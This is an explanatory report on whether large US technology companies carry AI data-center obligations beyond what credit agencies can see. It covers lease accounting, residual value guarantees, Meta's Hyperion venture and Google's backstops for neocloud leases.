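# Possible hidden AI debt at large technology companies: the S&amp;P Global warning of October 2026

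## The October 2026 warning and the finance behind it

The largest American technology companies are building AI data centers faster than they can pay for them with cash from their businesses. They cover part of the gap with ordinary borrowing and another part with leases, guarantees and long-term contracts, which can commit a company to large payments without appearing as debt in its accounts. On 19 October 2026 Mark Habib, global head for digital infrastructure at the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings, told a roundtable in London that the biggest of these companies probably have more AI-linked obligations than his agency can see.

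The companies he meant are the hyperscalers, which run data centers on the largest scale and either use the computing power themselves or rent it out. S&P counts six in the United States: Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX. The list is a matter of convention. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in January that the rival agency Moody's included CoreWeave where S&P now has SpaceX. Most people in the business would call CoreWeave a neocloud, a smaller company that rents out computing power mainly for AI and borrows heavily to build it. Hyperscalers can usually borrow far more cheaply than neoclouds, and much of the finance described below exists because of that difference.

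### What Habib said

The main record of the roundtable is a Reuters story by Jones (2026), *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*. Habib presented his claim as an inference, saying it was "safe to assume" that there was "more (debt) out there that we are not seeing". The brackets are in the Reuters text, so the word "debt" is probably an editor's addition. A moment later Habib himself used the broader word "liability". The difference matters because in most of the deals he had in mind, nobody lends money to a hyperscaler. He was talking about "interconnected financing structures", S&P's phrase for arrangements in which hyperscalers effectively guarantee huge data center projects or smaller AI companies. The more common name is circular financing, in which AI companies fund, guarantee and buy from one another.

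Habib gave two reasons for thinking that S&P's picture was incomplete. If a hyperscaler does not report an obligation, S&P will not find it in that company's disclosures. S&P also rates only some of the deals in which such obligations arise, and for the rest, he said, it "might not have the visibility". A lender to the project, another agency that rates the deal, or a reader of the partner company's accounts may know about a guarantee that S&P has missed.

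Habib did not say how large the missing amount was. Jones reported that S&P had no estimate of how much debt circular financing might add, though it was trying to take a "holistic" view. Habib named no company, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure* (2026). He also did not allege wrongdoing, and a company can keep a great deal off its balance sheet while following the accounting rules.

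Habib still saw the biggest risk to the hyperscalers' ratings as the possibility that they might not earn the profits they expect. Neocloud bonds had fallen sharply in the preceding weeks, and someone asked whether investors now saw more risk than the ratings reflected. Habib answered that S&P saw no major disconnect that would force it to change ratings "at this point", since it takes a longer view than markets do. He would reconsider if the spending clearly became unsustainable, either because the companies invested even more or because competition reduced their revenue. S&P had already cut Oracle's rating in July, to one level above junk.

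The word "hidden" comes largely from headlines, and some coverage also described the undisclosed amount as large. Within a day, the Chinese news agency Cailian Press ran Huang's (黄, 2026) *表外幽灵虎视眈眈？*, with a headline about an "off-balance-sheet ghost" and a large amount of undisclosed AI liabilities. The opening summary of Yang's (杨) *标普全球警告：美国科技巨头AI相关负债或超已知规模* also says the hyperscalers may hold a large amount of undisclosed debt. Habib gave no size, so his reported remarks don't support the word "large".

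The word also blurs three quite different situations:

- A company leaves an obligation off its balance sheet but describes it in the notes to its accounts, where anyone can read it.
- A company does not mention the obligation, but the other party to the deal does.
- Neither party discloses it anywhere public.

Any published total for off-balance-sheet obligations must be based on disclosures. Habib's remark was about obligations that S&P cannot see, which may include some of the second group and all of the third.

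### Balance sheets, notes and ratings

A balance sheet lists what a company owns on a given date (its assets) and what it owes (its liabilities). The difference belongs to the shareholders. Debt is one kind of liability, but a promise to pay does not automatically become a liability on the day a company makes it. Under accounting rules, whether it counts as one depends on tests of timing and likelihood.

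Two of these tests matter a great deal for data centers. Under US rules, according to the capital markets magazine IFR, a tenant does not have to count the rent for a renewal period until it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which may not happen until shortly before the renewal. The other test applies to a residual value guarantee (RVG), a tenant's promise that if it leaves, it will pay the landlord any shortfall between the building's value and an agreed threshold. The tenant does not have to count that promise unless a payment is "probable". An off-balance-sheet obligation is a commitment that the rules do not yet require a company to record. An RVG is also a contingent liability, because the tenant owes money only if an uncertain event happens.

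The notes are the explanatory pages after the balance sheet, where a company may describe leases it has signed but not yet begun, guarantees it has given and purchases it has promised to make. Auditors check the notes along with the rest of the accounts, so an obligation that appears there is effectively public. The figures can still mislead because, as Moody's (2026) pointed out in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, the amounts in the notes, like those on the balance sheet, depend on rules that "require significant judgment about the future".

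Professional investors knew this before Habib spoke. *Investor sentiment toward hyperscalers and data center infrastructure remains constructive but cautious* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that S&P staff who met investors in the first half of 2026 found them examining leases, guarantees and other contingent obligations. The investors worried that the usual measures of debt might not fully capture these claims on future cash.

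Many of the deals use a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that exists to own one project and borrow for it. If the project fails, the SPV's lenders can claim the project's assets, but they can pursue the company that uses the building only as far as its contracts with the SPV allow. S&P Global describes a large example on its page about digital infrastructure. Funds affiliated with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital created Beignet Investor LLC to hold 80% of a joint venture with Meta, which is building a data center campus of about two gigawatts in Louisiana. Beignet, not Meta, is the borrower of the $27.3 billion. S&P gave that debt a preliminary rating of A+, so its analysts have examined this deal closely, but Habib was concerned about deals that S&P is never asked to rate.

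A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to pay its debts in full and on time. On S&P's scale, ratings from AAA, the highest, down to BBB- are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative grade, or junk. All six hyperscalers are investment grade, but their ratings vary widely. The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026) gives Microsoft's rating as AAA. A table in GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers* (July 2026) lists S&P ratings of AA+ for Alphabet (the same as the US government), AA for Amazon, AA- for Meta, BBB+ for SpaceX and BBB- for Oracle.

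A lower credit rating makes borrowing more expensive because lenders want more interest from a borrower who is more likely to default. Many funds and insurers also limit how much junk-rated debt they hold, so a company that loses its investment-grade rating loses buyers for its bonds. On $10 billion of debt, one extra percentage point of interest costs $100 million a year. EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026) reported that in December 2026 S&P expected lenders to become more selective in 2027, with weaker borrowers paying more and losing access to the market sooner. A neocloud in that position would benefit from a guarantee from a hyperscaler with a better rating, and the hyperscaler has a reason to keep its own reported debt low.

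### Why the companies began to borrow

For most of the past decade, the hyperscalers earned enough to build data centers with cash and had little need to borrow. S&P Global (2026), in research from another part of the group, puts the capital spending of five hyperscalers over the past five years at $1.1 trillion and reports that stock analysts expect another $5.3 trillion by 2030. It concludes that the boom does not yet have the kind of financing that made the dot-com boom fragile. It sees the main danger in companies switching from cash to debt before their investments have proved profitable.

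S&P's rating analysts forecast even larger sums. They expect the six hyperscalers to spend more than $7 trillion on data centers and other AI-related capital investment between 2025 and 2030. That figure comes from an outlook of 3 September, and both Jones and Nangle (2026), in the Financial Times piece *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?*, repeat it. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) puts spending for 2027 alone at more than $1.3 trillion. The matching figure for 2026, about $870 billion, has weaker support because it appears in a Russian summary of S&P's research, Antipov (2026), *ИИ строят в долг*, while S&P's own press release gives no number for that year. It is plausible, though, since earlier in 2026 S&P had forecast about $750 billion for five companies, without SpaceX.

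Most of the $7 trillion is still to be spent. The forecasts for 2026 and 2027 add up to about $2.2 trillion, less than a third of the total. Even if the six companies had spent as much in 2025 as in 2026, they would have to average roughly $1.3 trillion a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach $7 trillion. In S&P's models, spending continues to grow from 2028, but more slowly.

S&P's forecasts have also worsened quickly. In the earlier report that The DESK summarized, S&P expected the five companies to reach $1 trillion of annual capital spending by 2029 and their cash flow to start recovering in 2027 or 2028. By late August, S&P expected the six companies to pass $1.3 trillion in 2027, with no recovery in cash flow before 2029. Adding SpaceX to the group explains some of the change in spending, but hardly all of it.

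"Cash flow" here means free operating cash flow, the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital spending. S&P Global Ratings expects it to be negative at all six companies in both 2026 and 2027. Published results already show declines. Amazon's free cash flow for the twelve months to June 2026 was minus $7.6 billion, down from $18.2 billion a year earlier, according to the trade publication CFO Dive. Meta's was still positive in the second quarter, at $784 million, but had fallen 91% in a year while its capital spending rose 83%.

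A company in this position has to draw on savings, sell new shares or borrow. By S&P's count, the hyperscalers issued $115 billion of debt in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $70 billion in all of 2025. This need not be a problem if the data centers earn enough, but S&P acknowledges that it lacks some of the information needed to judge whether they will. Nangle notes that the six companies do not publish figures for the return on their AI investments, so the agency assumes that the spending will pay off, with revenue growth accelerating in 2028. This helps explain why Habib ranked disappointing profits above unseen debt. If the assumption fails, earnings will fall short just as the guarantees start to cost money.

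Every bond a hyperscaler issues adds to its reported debt and brings it a little closer to a downgrade. Renting a building that someone else borrowed money to construct adds less to that debt, at least at first.

### One building, two balance sheets

Take two invented companies, Alder and Birch, that want identical data centers costing $10 billion each. Alder sells $10 billion of bonds at 6% interest and builds its own. Birch signs a lease with an SPV, which borrows $10 billion at the same 6% and builds. (A real SPV would usually have some money from its owners too.)

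Birch agrees to pay rent of $1 billion a year for four years, with options to renew for much longer. Four years' rent is far too little to repay the SPV's lenders, so Birch also gives an RVG. If Birch leaves after four years and the building is worth less than $8.25 billion, Birch will pay the difference. $8.25 billion is what the SPV would still owe at that point if it had passed all the rent on to its lenders.

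On the day the buildings open, the balance sheets show this:

| | Alder | Birch | The SPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Building, $10 billion | Right to use the building for four years, $3.5 billion | Building, $10 billion |
| Liabilities | Bonds, $10 billion | Lease payments, $3.5 billion | Loans, $10 billion |
| In the notes only | No guarantee | Guarantee of up to $8.25 billion | No guarantee |

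Birch's $3.5 billion is the present value of the rent, meaning the sum that would cover all four payments if it earned 6% in the meantime:

1/1.06 + 1/1.06² + 1/1.06³ + 1/1.06⁴ ≈ 3.5

Birch leaves out the renewals because it is not reasonably certain to renew, and the guarantee because it does not consider a payment probable. The remaining $6.5 billion is the present value of the $8.25 billion that Birch might have to pay in four years. When Birch signed the lease, before construction began, its balance sheet showed no lease liability, because a tenant records a lease only once it controls the building. All this assumes that the rules do not require Birch to consolidate the SPV, which would mean counting the SPV's loans as its own.

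Now suppose demand for AI disappoints, and after four years each building would sell for only $5 billion. Birch leaves and pays $3.25 billion under its guarantee. Alder, if it has paid its bondholders $1 billion a year, still owes $8.25 billion on a building worth $5 billion, so it is also $3.25 billion short. The two companies lose the same amount, although Alder reported nearly three times as much in liabilities on opening day. If the buildings had risen in value instead, Alder would have kept the gain, while Birch would have missed out on it by leaving.

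## How data center leases stay off the balance sheet

Birch reported only $3.5 billion for a $10 billion building because a tenant's liability covers the rent for the lease term, and Birch's term was four years. If it had signed for fifteen years at the same rent, with no right to leave, it would have reported about $9.7 billion for the same building on opening day.

### From signing a lease to recording it

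Since 2019, US rules have required public companies to record a liability for almost every lease longer than a year, so leasing does not by itself keep an obligation off the balance sheet. This applies both to finance leases, which resemble buying something with a loan, and to operating leases, which are closer to ordinary renting. The four-year lease on Meta's Louisiana project helps the company because a short term leaves fewer payments to count. MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an anonymous guide to the project, wrongly explains the short term as a way to qualify for operating treatment and so keep the lease off the balance sheet.

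A tenant records the liability when the lease commences, which is when the landlord hands over the building. Until then, the tenant describes the commitment in the notes to its financial statements. For a data center, the handover can be long after the lease is signed. In February 2026, Moody's noted that hyperscalers would not take control of some buildings for another two or three years. At the end of March 2026, Meta had about $183 billion of leases that had not yet commenced, mostly for data centers, with start dates as late as 2036.

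When the lease commences, the tenant works out its term. It counts the years it cannot cancel, and it adds a renewal period only if it is reasonably certain to renew, which Moody's takes to mean more than 70% certain. It then discounts the rent for those years to a present value, and adds any payment it will probably owe under an RVG. For a yearly rent R, a term of n years and an interest rate r:

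lease liability = R/(1 + r) + R/(1 + r)² + … + R/(1 + r)ⁿ + present value of any probable guarantee payment

The interest rate is usually the rate the tenant would pay to borrow a similar sum against collateral. For Birch, n was four and the guarantee payment was zero.

Once Birch becomes reasonably certain to renew, it has to recalculate the lease with a longer term and add the next four years of rent to its balance sheet. A tenant that renews this way could still occupy a building for twenty years without reporting much more than five years' rent at a time.

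### Why leases became shorter

American data center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years. Renewals had little effect on the accounts then because, as Moody's explains, companies generally recorded liabilities for about as long as they expected to earn revenue from the building.

AI changed this because the main components of an AI data center last four to six years, so a tenant deciding whether to stay for a second term is also deciding whether to fill the building with a new generation of chips. The chips cost much more than the rent, and the company may have to buy them seven years after signing the lease, when its plans for AI could be quite different. IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) also mentions doubts about whether AI will be profitable. Hyperscalers wanted the option to leave, and some first terms fell to four years.

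This leaves the landlord in the position of Birch's SPV, with a loan on a specialized building that may take twenty years of rent to repay and a tenant free to leave after four. Few lenders would accept that without a promise from someone with a strong credit rating. The promise can take several forms, including a take-or-pay contract, an agreement to pay for a fixed amount of computing power or electricity whether or not the buyer uses it. In the deals described here it is an RVG. If the tenant leaves, it owes

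payment = max(0, threshold − fair value)

where fair value is roughly what the building would fetch in a sale. If the building is worth more than the threshold, or if the tenant stays, it owes nothing under the guarantee. The threshold falls over the years, since the landlord should have repaid more of its debt by then.

A long lease would also protect the lenders, but the tenant would have to record all the rent as a liability. With a short lease and a residual value guarantee (RVG), the lenders receive rent while the tenant stays and a payment for any shortfall in the property's value if it leaves. According to Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025), the guarantee was decisive in setting off a bidding war among lenders for Meta's Louisiana project.

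### Meta's Hyperion campus

That project, called Hyperion, is the best documented of these deals. The joint venture between Meta and Blue Owl's funds is building the campus and will rent it to Meta. The bondholders have lent to Beignet, which holds the funds' 80% share of the venture.

The partners agreed to share about $27 billion of development costs in proportion to their stakes. Meta had already begun work on the site. MTS quotes Meta's October 2025 announcement that Blue Owl put in about $7 billion in cash and that Meta initially received about $3 billion back from the venture.

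Meta's leases begin in 2029. The first term is four years, with total rent of about $12.31 billion, or roughly $3.1 billion a year. Meta can then renew for a total of up to 20 years. Its residual value guarantee (RVG) covers the first 16 years of operations, with a threshold that starts near $28 billion and declines.

The lenders needed the guarantee because rent from the first term would leave most of the debt unpaid. Beignet's bonds pay 6.581% interest and run until 2049. If Beignet owed the full $27.3 billion when the leases began and all the rent from the four-year first term went to the bondholders, it would still owe them more than $21 billion at the end of that term. In practice it would probably owe more, because Meta is entitled to some of the income through its stake in the venture.

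In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Meta put its maximum possible loss on the venture at $45.99 billion. The parts of that sum appear in different places:

| Meta's exposure to Hyperion, 31 March 2026 | Amount | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in the venture | $2.37 billion | Balance sheet |
| Rent for the first four years | $12.31 billion | Notes only |
| Money Meta still expects to put in | About $3 billion | Notes only, within the total |
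| Threshold of the RVG | About $28 billion | Notes only |

(The third amount is what remains after subtracting the others from the total.) About 5% of the exposure was on Meta's balance sheet.

The $46 billion is the most Meta could lose on the guarantee, and a poor forecast of what it will pay. To lose that much, Meta would have to leave before the threshold fell, and the campus would have to be worth nothing. The amount that reaches the balance sheet in 2029 will also be a poor forecast. If the buildings all open together and Meta discounts the rent at 5%, it will record a liability of about $11 billion. If it stays for the full 20 years and the rent never rises, it will pay more than $61 billion.

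Meta published most of this information, so Hyperion is among the obligations that a company leaves off its balance sheet but describes in the notes. Some important details are still missing. Meta's notes do not give a schedule for the declining threshold, and MTS reports that the bonds' offering document is available only to large institutional investors. An ordinary reader can therefore find the most Meta could lose but has little information for estimating its probable loss.

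### Who controls the venture?

This accounting depends on Meta not having to consolidate the Hyperion venture. A majority shareholder normally consolidates the company it owns, but the venture is a variable interest entity (VIE), roughly a company whose share ownership is a poor guide to who controls it or bears its risks. US rules require a business to consolidate a VIE, whatever its shareholding, if it both has the power to direct the activities that most affect the VIE's economic performance and stands to bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant.

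Meta's significant exposure to losses is hard to dispute because it gave a guarantee with a $28 billion threshold. Its case for not consolidating the venture therefore depends on whether it has power over the venture's most important decisions. Meta concluded that the decisions with the greatest effect on the venture concern remarketing, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. Meta does not control those decisions, so it does not consolidate the venture, even though it manages the construction and will manage the property.

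There is some logic to this. While Meta stays, the contract largely fixes what the venture earns, and the big uncertainty is what the campus would be worth to somebody else. But remarketing begins only if Meta leaves, which Meta alone decides. A February news report, reposted in Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting* (2026), called Meta's position debatable and said it had drawn scrutiny from investors and lawmakers. The report noted that Meta knows how to run AI data centers while Blue Owl is a financier, so the venture's success will depend on Meta's decisions and expertise.

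Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the accounting but marked it as a critical audit matter, a label American auditors must use when important parts of the accounts involve especially difficult judgment. EY wrote that checking Meta's conclusion was "especially challenging" because it took significant judgment to identify the activities that mattered most and to decide whether Meta had the power to direct them. The label does not mean EY found an error, and EY gave Meta's accounts a clean opinion. However, the February report called such a label rare for a specific, high-profile transaction at a major client.

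TipRanks reported in October 2025 that Meta had obtained a private letter from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, confirming its planned accounting. If so, Meta seems to have expected questions about the accounting, and the regulator looked at the plan before most investors did. The letter's terms are not public.

IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion piece, argued that other companies could not rely on the deal as a template because another auditor might judge such a close call differently. It also questioned whether the structure had been worthwhile. Meta still had room to borrow, and it accepted a higher interest cost than on its ordinary bonds. The Beignet bonds rose by about 10 points after trading began, which suggests that the first buyers got them cheaply.

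Meta, the first company to use this structure, announced a very similar venture in July 2026 for a campus in El Paso, Texas, this time with the investment firm BlackRock. According to Meta (2026), BlackRock's funds will own 80% and Meta 20%, development will cost about $14 billion, and BlackRock's side will raise $12.5 billion of debt. The leases last four years, with four options to extend them for a total of up to 20 years. Meta's guarantee again covers 16 years, with a threshold that starts at about $13 billion.

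### An expected cost recorded at zero

Meta has recorded no liability for the Hyperion guarantee because it does not consider a payment probable, which in US accounting means likely to happen. This test is sensible for judging whether a company will pay, but it is a crude way to value a guarantee, because a company records nothing for a payment that has a one-in-five chance of happening.

The Birch example shows how much this leaves out. Suppose that on opening day Birch estimates a 65% chance that it will renew for another four years. If it leaves, the building has a 60% chance of being worth only $5 billion and a 40% chance of being worth at least the guaranteed $8.25 billion.

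| After year four | Chance | What Birch pays |
|---|---|---|
| Birch renews | 65% | $4 billion in rent over four years |
| Birch leaves and the building is worth $5 billion | 21% | $3.25 billion under the guarantee |
| Birch leaves and the building has held its value | 14% | Nothing |

The guarantee has an expected cost of 21% of $3.25 billion, or about $680 million. Birch records none of it, because a 21% chance is not probable. Birch also leaves out the $4 billion of rent, because a 65% chance is not "reasonably certain". Yet there is an 86% chance that Birch will have to pay at least $3.25 billion after year four.

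This is the core of Moody's February argument. Meta will either renew its leases and pay more rent, or leave and perhaps owe money under its guarantee, and the accounts can omit both possibilities because neither is likely enough on its own. Renewing is less bad because the rent pays for the use of a data center, while a payment under the guarantee buys nothing. But a lender who wants to know how much cash a company has already committed needs to consider both.

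The 60% in the example is deliberately high because a hyperscaler is most likely to give up a data center when demand for computing power is weak, which is also when the building would sell for the least. An analyst who multiplied the chance of leaving by the chance of a low price, as if the two were unrelated, would underestimate the guarantee's risk.

If Birch had made the same promise outside a lease, it would have had to record a liability from the start. Moody's notes that US companies generally record a new guarantee at its fair value, which for Birch would be at least about $500 million, even if payment was unlikely. Moody's counts such a liability as debt if it is large enough to matter. An RVG in a lease is exempt from the fair-value rule, so the tenant records no liability at first and can go years without recording one.

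Moody's considers it reasonable to value the guarantee at or near zero before the tenant moves in. But it objects that as long as the tenant remains unsure whether it will renew, it does not have to update its original disclosure about the guarantee, so the expected payment could grow for years without investors seeing it. Moody's wants companies to report any important change in that expected payment, since an increase would be a sign to investors that the value of the data center was in doubt.

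### How S&P and Moody's treated the guarantee

The rating agencies S&P and Moody's calculate their own figure for a company's debt, called adjusted debt, which includes leases and other obligations that resemble borrowing. They could therefore count Meta's guarantee even if Meta does not record it on its balance sheet.

S&P had to decide first because Beignet hired it to rate the bonds. It rated them A+, one notch below Meta's own rating, and The Information lists the RVG among the features that reduced the risk in S&P's analysis. IFR reported that S&P acknowledged the importance of the Louisiana site to Meta would normally be a reason to consolidate the venture, but thought the deal left Meta enough freedom to leave. S&P also added nothing to Meta's own debt for the RVG, because of "significant headroom between the RVG and a third-party appraisal value". An outside appraiser had valued the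 campus well above the threshold, so Meta could leave and still owe nothing. S&P said it might change this over time, whatever the accounting treatment.

The guarantee counts toward Beignet's rating, but S&P added nothing for it to Meta's debt. These treatments can be consistent if Meta is unlikely to have to pay, because a guarantee protects lenders even when no one expects to use it, as fire insurance does for a mortgage. But an insurer still sets money aside for unlikely fires, so a low chance of payment doesn't fully explain S&P's figure of zero.

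A lot therefore depends on the appraisal, and an appraisal made while hyperscalers are competing for data centers is weak evidence of what this campus would be worth after Meta left. Meta's partners are building it for a single tenant, and few other companies could use it all. In favor of S&P's position, the threshold falls each year, so the headroom will grow if the campus holds its value. Meta also cannot both renew the lease on a building and pay for leaving it, so an agency that counted 20 years of rent and the whole guarantee would count some of the same risk twice.

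S&P's adjusted debt figure for Meta may also end up including roughly twice as much rent as Meta's balance sheet. According to MTS, S&P will count eight years of rent when the leases begin, which amounts to assuming one renewal. This is not certain, because MTS relies partly on secondary reports of S&P's analysis. If MTS is right, the choice not to count the guarantee looks less generous.

Moody's did not rate the Beignet bonds. TipRanks reported that when the deal was new, both agencies said it would not affect Meta's rating for the time being. After Meta's annual report came out, Moody's published a report on 23 February 2026 criticizing the accounting. It said it would probably add to a company's debt if the reported lease liability understated the cash the company was likely to pay through renewal, the guarantee or both. For the arrangement Meta had disclosed, it said only that it "may"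 make such an adjustment. David Gonzales, who co-wrote the report, told IFR that Meta's disclosures had prompted the tougher view. He said the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction" and that Moody's would consider adjustments case by case.

S&P and Moody's differed in emphasis. S&P looked at the value of the building and thought a payment was unlikely. Moody's looked at everything Meta might have to pay after the first four years and thought the accounts probably missed some of it. But the agencies were closer than IFR implied by presenting this as a clash, because S&P had reserved the right to add the guarantee later and Moody's had said only that it might do so.

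Neither agency appears to have announced a change in how it treats the guarantee since then. In August 2026 S&P Global Ratings said RVGs and similar structures were making credit analysis more complex, and it was monitoring the treatment of debt-like obligations. Its view of the bonds also seems unchanged. Fi-Desk's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre* reports that S&P gave the El Paso debt a preliminary rating of A+, the same as Beignet's. Fitch, the third large agency, expected to rate the El Paso debt a notch higher, at AA-.

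Even so, on 30 October 2026 S&P changed the outlook on Meta's AA- rating from stable to negative, a warning that it might lower the rating. Rijo (2026), in *Meta faces S&P downgrade as 2027 AI capex forecast tops $225bn*, reports that S&P expects Meta's leverage to rise from about 0.1 in 2025 to 1.3 by 2028. Leverage is adjusted debt divided by EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, a rough measure of the cash a business generates to support its debt). S&P thinks the ratio could pass 1.0, the limit for Meta's present rating, as early as 2027.

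*S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks of the AI spending* (Estrada, 2026) attributes most of that increase to Meta's decision to lease data centers. The October warning therefore supports part of Moody's February argument, that leases would add a great deal to hyperscalers' debt. It does not settle the disagreement over the guarantee, because S&P can reach 1.3 by counting rent and has given no sign that it now expects Meta to pay anything for leaving Louisiana.

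### Oracle's unconditional rent in Michigan

Meta kept a right to leave the Hyperion data center and guaranteed the site's value if it does. Oracle made a simpler promise to investors in a Michigan data center project, which was to pay rent from a set date even if the building isn't finished. The details come from Deep News' *Credit Ratings for AI Data Center Bonds Show Stark Divergence*, which retells a Bloomberg interview with Anubhav Arora, a senior director at Fitch.

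Arora explained that in many of these deals rent does not start until the project is complete, which investors can overlook when the tenant is famous. If an SPV has borrowed $10 billion at 6% and its building opens a year late, it must pay $600 million in interest for that year with no rent coming in. An RVG may not help, because it protects lenders when a tenant leaves and the building is worth too little. Under the Michigan terms, Oracle bears the cost of the delay.

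Deep News says that the project received Fitch's highest credit score in the sector up to then, although Oracle is the financially weakest of the big tenants. That "score" may be something narrower than a credit rating, because bonds that depend on Oracle's rent can hardly be much safer than Oracle, which S&P rates one level above junk, whereas Fitch expected to give Meta's El Paso debt AA-. The score may mean only that Fitch thought Oracle's terms unusually protective. An unconditional promise removes one of the ways bondholders could lose money, but it also removes a way for Oracle to get out of the deal.

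The promise does not bring the lease onto Oracle's balance sheet any sooner, because under US rules Oracle records the liability only when it controls the building. A rating agency can count it earlier. PPC Land reports that S&P added $260 billion to its calculation of Oracle's debt to account for rent on leases that would begin between the company's 2027 and 2029 financial years. At last report, however, S&P still counted Meta's Hyperion guarantee as zero.

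## How large companies guarantee smaller ones

Meta and Oracle made their promises about data centers they plan to use themselves. In the deals closest to Habib's warning, a hyperscaler gives a backstop guarantee for a data center that another company will use, promising to pay the weaker company's rent or debt if that company cannot. Google has given tens of billions of dollars' worth of these guarantees.

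### Why lenders want a stronger name

Suppose a neocloud agrees to rent a data center for ten years, and a developer wants to borrow the money to build it. The rent will repay the loan, so lenders need to believe that the neocloud will keep paying for all ten years. But the neocloud may be only a few years old, with no credit rating and one or two big customers. Many lenders would refuse, and the rest would charge high interest.

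Capacity's *What is circular financing in AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that investors prefer hyperscalers as tenants because their credit is easier to judge. When the tenant is a neocloud, investors increasingly want a guarantee from its parent company or a credit "wrapper" from a hyperscaler. With a wrapper, lenders can focus less on the neocloud and more on whether the hyperscaler would pay.

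### Google's promise at Lake Mariner

Bitcoin miners own sites with the large electricity connections that AI companies badly want, and several miners now build data centers for them. One of these miners, TeraWulf, has a campus called Lake Mariner in upstate New York. TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US market regulator, describes a deal from August 2025 and includes a copy of the contract with Google. A TeraWulf subsidiary, Akela Data, borrows to build the data centers. Fluidstack, a neocloud, rents them for ten years, and Google backstops the rent.

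At first the leases covered two buildings and $3.7 billion of rent, and Google backstopped $1.8 billion of it, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf, Fluidstack Expand AI Campus to 360 MW with Google's $3.2B Backing* (2025). Fluidstack leased a third building within days. *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements With Fluidstack*, by TeraWulf's law firm Paul, Weiss, puts the new totals at $6.7 billion of rent and a $3.2 billion backstop.

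Google took its fee in warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. For the first two buildings, it received warrants for about 41 million TeraWulf shares at one cent each, so it could buy all of them for roughly $410,000. After the expansion, its warrants amounted to about 14% of TeraWulf. Google guarantees Fluidstack's rent, but TeraWulf's shareholders paid for the guarantee by giving up part of their company.

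The backstop takes effect only when each lease begins, after Akela has finished the building. If construction stalls, Google owes the lenders nothing under the backstop. Google has to pledge its warrants to the lenders until the backstop takes effect, but this gives them only modest protection because the warrants would probably be worth little if TeraWulf were in trouble. Oracle's unconditional promise in Michigan does cover the risk of stalled construction.

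If Fluidstack becomes insolvent or defaults on its rent once the lease is running, Akela notifies Google, which has 30 days to check the facts and respond. Google must either pay the overdue rent and take over the lease, or pay a termination fee, up to a limit that depends on the date, and let Akela end the lease.

The contract limits Google's choice, which TeraWulf's summary presents as free. During the first six years, Google can pay the fee instead of becoming the tenant only if the building is less than half full of equipment, measured by the electricity the equipment could use. Otherwise Google must become the tenant, although it then has a right to end the lease early. If Fluidstack has missed payments but is not insolvent, Google can also postpone the decision by covering the rent while Akela pursues Fluidstack for the money, in court if necessary.

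If Google pays a termination fee, it receives a share of Akela equal to the fee divided by the total cost of developing the site. A fee of $900 million on a site that cost $1.8 billion, for example, would give Google half the company. The money goes into an account that Google and Akela agree on with Akela's lenders.

Google's backstop ends once Google has either paid the fee and received its shares or taken over the lease and paid the overdue rent. It also ends if Akela transfers the lease to an operator that doesn't meet the lease's standards and the lease terminates as a result.

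### More sites, and Anthropic behind them

Google made similar promises at other sites. *Fluidstack Announces $3 Billion in Contracted Revenue for 10-Year HPC Data Center* (2025), from Fluidstack's law firm, Cooley, covers a lease with another bitcoin miner, Cipher. Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership With Fluidstack* covers a joint venture in Abernathy, Texas.

| Developer and site | Fluidstack's commitment | Google's backstop |
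|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf, Lake Mariner, New York | $6.7 billion over 10 years | $3.2 billion |
| Cipher, Texas | About $3 billion over 10 years | $1.4 billion |
| TeraWulf and Fluidstack, Abernathy, Texas | $9.5 billion over 25 years | $1.3 billion |

Google covers a little under half the rent in the ten-year deals, but only about 14% at Abernathy. It gave all these backstops to support the developers' borrowing, so the amounts probably depend more on the debt than on the rent.

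智通财经's *谷歌母公司为Anthropic提供350亿美元融资支持 加码美国AI数据中心建设* (2026) reported in June that Fluidstack would supply computing power to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from five sites with Google backstops. Two are TeraWulf's and one is Cipher's. The others are a Louisiana data center built by Hut 8 and an Indiana project by a joint venture between Fluidstack and Next Frontier. Developers had issued more than $15 billion of Google-guaranteed bonds for the five sites in nine months.

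Those bonds still have junk ratings, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in *The AI infrastructure financing loop* (Djouad, 2026). Djouad quotes John Yovanovic of MetLife Investment Management, who said that buyers of junk-rated data center debt were for the most part "effectively taking the credit risk of the Mag Seven", seven huge technology companies that include Alphabet. That description is too generous for these bonds. If Google stood behind every payment from the first day, they should have a rating close to Alphabet's AA+. Buyers also depend on a former bitcoin miner to finish the building, and Google's promise has a limit.

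In 2026 Google began supporting deals in which Anthropic itself is the tenant. TeraWulf signed a 20-year lease with Anthropic in July for a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, and expects about $19 billion in revenue from the lease. In November, 金融界's *谷歌为190亿美元AI数据中心租约提供信用支持，Anthropic算力支出激增77%* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Google had agreed to provide credit support. TeraWulf's chief financial officer, Patrick Fleury, said that investment-grade support had improved the financing terms. The $19 billion is expected rent, not the amount Google guaranteed or the amount TeraWulf will borrow.

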